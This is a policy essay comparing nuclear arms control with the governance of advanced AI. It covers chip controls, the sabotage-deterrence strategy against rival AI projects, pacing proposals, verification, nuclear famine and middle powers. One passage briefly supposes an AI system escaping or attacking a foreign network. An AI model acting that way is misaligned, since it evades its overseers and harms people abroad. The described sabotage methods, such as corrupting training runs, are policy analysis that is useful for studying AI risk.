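Nuclear-armed states can also use force to prevent proliferation. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, just after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Waltz had argued that an attacker would have to strike a nuclear programme repeatedly or occupy the country, and in this case the two states attacked again within nine months, in a second war that began on 28 February 2026.

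The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also left inspectors knowing much less about the country's nuclear programme. Before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation after the bombing, and the agency could no longer confirm where the material was. A year later, the American and British delegates at the review conference still complained that Iran would not cooperate with inspectors.

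The attacks on Iran also gave other governments a reason to want a finished bomb. Iran had no nuclear weapons and lost major facilities, while North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and nobody has bombed its reactors. Force can delay a programme, and the threat of force may discourage other states from starting one. But it works best against states that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it is a poor way to restrain states that already have them.

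### Chips as a control point

AI has no equivalent of the NPT, but it depends on a scarce input, advanced chips. Officials can count chips, which can't be copied the way ideas or model weights can. Almost all of the best chips come from TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each recipient, buyers would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be.

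A trusted computer could also check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than about 500 km away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it arrive sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that several such computers could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. Chips could also be made to need regular electronic permission to keep working, so that a stolen one would eventually stop.

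Chips are still harder to control than uranium. Almost nobody outside a government has a good reason to buy weapons-grade uranium, while thousands of ordinary businesses want AI chips. Software is also improving, so at the rate Kembery cites, a task that takes 100,000 chips today will take 12,500 of the same chips in two years. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of an AI capability much more easily than they can prevent it.

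Chinese developers have also been able to rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary, so enforcement will depend on whether data centres know who their customers really are.

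Smuggling is the other large gap. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, they have increased its supply by half but are only about 3 per cent of the world total. Losing that share of the world's weapons-grade uranium would be disastrous, because a few dozen kilograms are enough for a bomb. For chips, a leak of that size matters much less if the aim is to preserve a large American lead in compute than if it is to stop a small group from running a dangerous model.

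The American export controls also offer China nothing in return, whereas the NPT offers states civilian nuclear technology and at least a promise of disarmament. The controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips, and if those companies succeed, the United States will lose this means of control. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead that Beijing will come to guard its chips out of self-interest, since it doesn't want terrorists to have them either. They point to the 1990s, when the United States helped Russia secure Soviet nuclear material.

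### Deterrence by sabotage

Export controls can't stop a superpower that already has large data centres, so *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage. If one state tried to build superintelligence and dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. No state would try, because each would expect to be sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

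Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI developers. It might then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, or bomb the building. At the top, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think this situation already exists, because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

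Governments would have to maintain this balance. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to make the ladder of escalation clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They think the threat of sabotage could also encourage openness, because a state would be less likely to have its data centre sabotaged if it let inspectors confirm that the centre served only ordinary customers.

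The strategy has two other parts. States would compete by building up their own economies, chip factories and armed forces. They would also keep dangerous AI from terrorists by controlling chips, protecting model weights, and agreeing not to publish any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, depends on concentration because it assumes that only a few rational governments have enough chips for a threatening project. Each additional government capable of sabotage also adds another chance of a needless attack, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

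Even with two governments, it is unclear what should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of copies of a model improve the next model without human help. But companies already use AI in their research, and the share of work it does can rise gradually without crossing an obvious threshold. A state may therefore attack too early and start a needless conflict, or wait until it is too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining these thresholds among their "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no clear test of success.

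Detection is weak for a similar reason. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating, and the decisive advance might be a new method that a few researchers discuss in private. If autonomous research also condensed ten years of progress into one, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it might, a rival that took a month to notice would fall as far behind as it now does in ten months.

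MAIM also has to be far more reliable than nuclear deterrence, because it threatens a state's AI project and not the country itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values dominance at 1,000 and would lose 50 if saboteurs wrecked its project. On average it gains by trying unless sabotage has more than about a 95 per cent chance of success. If failure instead meant nuclear retaliation and a loss of 10,000, a chance of about 9 per cent would be enough to deter it. Sabotage may also only delay a determined state. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the secret attacks they describe to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021.

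The higher steps on the escalation ladder, such as bombing, are dangerous because the main targets belong to nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that better cyberattacks would make bombing unnecessary, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. This is a fair reason to adopt their measures for avoiding misunderstandings, but a much weaker reason to rely on sabotage to prevent a race.

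### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could promise each other to slow down.

The government's first response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to machines that far surpass people. It is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

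Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's race model, making all three companies devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety instead of 5 per cent lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to about 4 per cent. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they illustrate how little an audit can do about competition. All six signatories are American, so the accord does nothing to restrain Chinese developers.

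Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed stronger measures in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and that let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

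Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which fits Gan's finding that a company achieves little by slowing down alone.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term for rules that come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. Testing that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most expensive models, which small companies can't afford to train anyway.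 The charge is a good reason to examine who gains from the plan's details, but a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make a disaster less likely.

A law in only the United States or China would still leave the other free to race. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first official dialogue on AI under Trump in September 2026, even as he publicly rejected restrictions on the technology. After the Washington summit that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up the planned channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

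The channel could be useful if an AI system escaped or attacked a foreign network, because a quick warning might stop the other government from assuming the worst. But by mid-November, before the next round of talks, neither side had said who would staff it, what kind of incident would require a warning, or what would happen afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After setting up their hotline in 1963, Washington and Moscow took nine years to agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles, and governments may have much less time to agree on limits for AI.

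### What can inspectors check?

Limits on a technology are only as good as each side's ability to check whether the other is keeping them. The table compares what inspectors would look for.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI chips | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheater has to hide | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb | Perhaps 100,000 chips for a leading model | A sample too small to see |
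| What outsiders can see | Missile silos, submarines in port, large enrichment plants | Large data centres and their power supply | Very little |
| What they can't easily see | Warheads in storage | What the chips are computing | The purpose of an experiment |
| International inspections today | IAEA visits to non-nuclear states, none of American or Russian warheads | None | None, only voluntary declarations |

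New START worked because it mostly limited things that were easy to count. Satellites could find missile silos, and inspectors could visit a base and check how many warheads a particular missile carried. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, which either side could load onto its missiles later. A treaty covering every warhead, which the Trump administration wants, would require inspectors to enter storage sites and confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it was made.

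Chips are promising to monitor because a cheater would need so many of them. With their cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100 chips use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could also check declared chips by sampling. If a country had secretly removed 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random check of 100 serial numbers would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had removed 1,000, the chance would be 63 per cent.

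These checks would show where the chips were, but not whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules, so neither country would have to show its secrets to a foreign official. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Inspectors would also miss a finished model, which fits on a few storage drives and needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

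Biological weapons programmes contain almost nothing to count, because a pathogen reproduces, so a state doesn't have to stockpile it, and the same equipment can make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union break it for years. Its members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Even if only two states could engineer a pandemic, each would find it very hard to prove to the other that it had stopped working on one.

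## Who would bear the harm, and what say do other states have?

An agreement among the few states that have a dangerous technology would reflect their own interests, and most of the people at risk live elsewhere. The nine nuclear states contain about 46 per cent of the world's population, and the United States and China together account for about 21 per cent.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The usual example is a factory that saves money by polluting a river. A state with a catastrophic capability is in a similar position, because it gains the security, prestige or economic lead but bears only part of the expected harm.

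Suppose that a state has 4 per cent of the world's people, or 320 million out of 8 billion, and its government counts only their lives. It is considering a step, such as rushing a new AI system into service, that it values as much as saving a million citizens. The step also carries a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected loss is 320,000 citizens, so the government goes ahead. If it counted everyone, the expected loss would be 8 million lives and it would refuse. This government would accept a risk of up to 0.31 per cent, which is 25 times as much as it would accept if it counted all lives equally. (The benefit and the risk are invented, but 4 per cent is roughly the American share.)

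A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the government's own citizens, which gives it some reason to be careful. It has less reason when the harm falls mostly abroad. If only 1 per cent of the victims were its own citizens, the government would accept 100 times as much risk.

### Nuclear famine

Scientists have estimated this kind of harm most fully for nuclear war. Burning cities would send up soot, and any that reached the stratosphere would stay there for years because rain couldn't wash it out. It would spread around the world and block sunlight.

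In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists led from Rutgers University estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They put six amounts of soot from earlier war scenarios into a climate model, then used the resulting changes in sunlight, temperature and rainfall in models of four major crops and of ocean fishing. From these they calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after it had used up its stores. For the estimates below, they assumed that countries stopped trading food and that people ate half of the grain now fed to livestock.

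| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Size of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

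The last row shows a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, and the others show wars between India and Pakistan. In every case the famine kills at least nine times as many people as the bombs. The largest war would cool the world's farmland by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole planet was on average about 5°C cooler during the last ice age than it is now.

Much of the harm would fall on countries that took no part in the war. In the India–Pakistan war scenario with 27 million tonnes of soot, if farmers kept feeding their animals as usual, the food supply would fall by 83 per cent in Russia, 64 per cent in China and 62 per cent in the United States. It would fall by only 2 per cent in India and rise by 18.5 per cent in Pakistan. These figures count only the effects of the changed climate, not the damage bombs would do to farms, roads and ports. Many African and Middle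 Eastern countries would also suffer severely if exporters kept their grain at home.

The estimated death tolls depend heavily on how people share food. If countries shared it evenly, wasted none and ate all the grain they now feed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest India–Pakistan war modelled. The Rutgers team thinks such sharing is unlikely. The estimates leave out adaptations that could lower the tolls, such as greenhouses and hardier crops, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser that could raise them.

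The estimate of more than 2 billion deaths is also for a bigger war than India and Pakistan could probably fight today. Together they have about 360 warheads, fewer than the 500 in the largest scenario, and most of their warheads probably have yields well below 100 kilotons. For a war with 250 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, the estimate is 926 million deaths.

### How much soot would rise?

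Critics mostly dispute the amount of soot. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether so much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories generally don't. In 2018, for example, a team at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated a war with 100 weapons and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. The team's critics replied that it had chosen a suburb with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too early.

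Ross connects this split to the interests of the laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. Many of the university scientists wanted to discourage the arms race, so neither group is neutral. That is a good reason to check both groups' assumptions, but it isn't evidence of how a modern city would burn.

The US Congress ordered an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It contains no new modelling and no estimate of deaths. The reviewers found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond to the damage. They also suggested planning around smaller wars than many earlier studies had used. Their largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the Rutgers team's largest.

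Errors of this kind multiply. Suppose scientists could be wrong by a factor of two, in either direction, about how much of a city burns, how much soot each tonne of fuel produces, and how much of that soot reaches the stratosphere. If all three estimates were double the true value, the true amount of soot would be an eighth of the prediction, or about 19 million tonnes instead of 150 million. That is still more soot than in the second row of the table, where 926 million people starve.

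Even in the worst estimate, by the Rutgers team, around a billion people would survive. Hunger would kill 5.3 billion and the bombs 360 million, out of the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion that the team used. Australia and New Zealand would lose less food than most countries. Our World in Data notes that researchers disagree about whether a nuclear winter might kill everyone. For that to happen, something else would also have to kill the survivors, such as disease, further wars or the collapse of farming during about a decade of cold.

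A severe nuclear winter would make the externality smaller, because the attacker would starve too. In the largest war, Russia and the United States would each lose about 99 per cent of their food supply. Some scientists call this "self-assured destruction", because a first strike would ruin the attacker even if its enemy never fired back. Other states have a strong interest in finding out whether the estimates are right, since a nuclear-armed government that ignores foreign deaths might still listen to evidence about its own harvests.

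### Do the people at risk deserve a say?

Most of us think it is wrong to expose other people to serious danger for our own benefit without asking them. A company that wants to store explosives next to a village owes the villagers a hearing, even if an explosion is unlikely. By the same reasoning, people in Chile or Nigeria deserve a say about American warheads and Chinese AI, because they could die in a disaster they had no part in causing.

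It is harder to decide how much say other states should have. Giving every government a veto would be unworkable, because almost anything a large country does puts foreigners at some slight risk. Other states could more modestly ask for information about the dangers, a place in the negotiations and help for victims. Governments are also imperfect representatives of the people at risk, since North Koreans, for example, have no more control over their government's nuclear weapons than Chileans do.

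Fairness may also make agreements easier to reach. Natalie Jones argues in *The Era of Global Risk* that rich countries damaged trust and delayed action on climate change by playing down their own responsibility.

One objection is that many states without nuclear weapons have accepted the risk in return for protection. NATO has 29 such members, and Japan, South Korea and Australia also rely on American weapons. Some politicians in these countries want to go further. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, the campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) describes a debate in Japan about relaxing its long-standing principles to allow American nuclear weapons into the country.

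This is a fair reply to those 32 governments, but they are only about a sixth of the UN members without nuclear weapons. Poland can accept a risk on behalf of Poles in return for American protection, but not on behalf of Nigerians. Poland's choice isn't entirely free, since it wants protection partly because Russia has nuclear weapons.

Most governments want AI's benefits and are trying to attract data centres, but this doesn't show that they support a race to build it. A country can gain a great deal from AI without gaining anything from the race. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

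A government that counted only its own 4 per cent of the world's people would get the same result, because it would count 4 per cent of the deaths on each side of the comparison. The extra value of being ahead of its rivals would push it towards haste, and countries outside the race get none of that value.

### The prohibition treaty

States without nuclear weapons have had some success in limiting them. In 1958 Ireland proposed an agreement at the United Nations to prevent their spread, ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. In 1967 Latin American states agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region, and all five recognised nuclear states later promised not to use them, or threaten to use them, against the states in the agreement.

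The most ambitious attempt is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). These countries have less than half of the world's population, because over half lives in the nine nuclear states and the 32 allies that rely on American protection.

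The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Its members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*). They also agreed to set up an international system to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, 2026, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*). All of this passed by consensus, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty's final document in May, but consensus is much easier to reach without the nuclear states, which stayed away.

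No nuclear state has joined, so the treaty has not directly removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful, as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines did for mines, even in some countries that never signed. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A stigma may therefore be weakest when states feel most threatened, which is also when the danger of war is greatest.

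### The Marshall Islands go to court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, filed cases against all nine nuclear states at the International Court of Justice. The United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons in the islands between 1946 and 1958. The Marshall Islands accused the nuclear states of breaching a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith, which the court had set out in a 1996 advisory opinion.

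The court can hear a case only if both states accept its authority. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance, and the other six declined. In October 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It found that the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to the three states beforehand, so no legal dispute had existed when it sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

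The Marshall Islands had therefore come close to a full hearing against a nuclear-armed state. A few months later, Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's authority. It now excludes cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear states also agree to let the court hear them.

### Two scientific panels

Ireland and New Zealand have since tried to influence the nuclear-armed states with evidence. A coalition of 48 countries backed their proposal for a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security). The General Assembly approved the panel in December 2024, and its 21 members will report in 2027. According to the United Nations, its last comparable study dates from 1988.

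Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France, Russia and Britain voted against the panel, China voted for it, and most other nuclear states abstained. France and Britain also reportedly tried and failed to persuade their NATO allies to oppose it. The allies' refusal suggests that a government can rely on American weapons and still want to know what a nuclear war would do to it.

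The General Assembly created a similar panel for AI in 2025. It has since appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates to serve until February 2029 and publish annual reports, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States voted against the appointments. The panel covers only non-military AI, which excludes AI in nuclear command. Austria and Mexico held a discussion on that subject with the campaign group ICAN at the prohibition treaty's conference.

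Neither panel can order a state to do anything, but both can give outsiders an independent account of the dangers. This matters because the governments and companies that own warheads and unreleased AI models hold most of the detailed information about them.

### Could middle powers restrain an AI race?

Some states without frontier AI have much more influence over it than the Marshall Islands had over nuclear weapons. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which builds machines for making chips. South Korea makes most of the specialised memory used in AI chips, and Japan supplies important chipmaking chemicals and equipment. The European Union can restrict access to a market of about 450 million people.

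In 2025 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and several colleagues proposed that such middle powers act together to prevent superintelligence. Members would promise not to build it themselves and would restrict trade with countries that refused to join. Pressure on the United States and China would increase as the group grew.

A group of states could solve a problem that no member could solve alone. Suppose that stopping exports of chip-making machines would cost the Netherlands 1 unit and bring the world safety worth 100 units. With about 0.2 per cent of the world's people, the Netherlands would get only 0.2 units of that benefit, so it would keep exporting. A coalition with 15 per cent of the world's people would get 15 units and could easily compensate the Dutch.

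The coalition would still need to withstand pressure from the superpowers. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over their sale. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also depend on the United States for defence. The places with the most influence over chips are therefore among those least able to use it against Washington. They have already helped to restrict China's chip supply at American urging, and a coalition that put pressure only on China would help the United States in the race.

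Middle powers might also prefer to build frontier AI themselves. They would gain economically, depend less on foreign companies and have something to bargain with. But a successful joint laboratory would add another competitor to the race, and its members would have less reason to support limits once they had a lead to protect. States that were shut out and couldn't catch up might look for cheaper ways to protect themselves, including biological or nuclear weapons.

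Far more states could have built a nuclear bomb than did, which gives some reason to expect restraint with AI. But restraint may be harder this time, because a government could give up the bomb and keep nuclear power, while the same AI model might run hospitals and help design weapons. Most governments will want capable AI of some kind, though a national model for schools or local languages, well behind the frontier, would add little to the danger. I think middle powers would do more good by offering chips and equipment in return for inspections and a voice in setting limits than by trying to catch up, because they would be using their influence without adding another state with frontier AI. The offer would be credible only if they accepted the same inspections.
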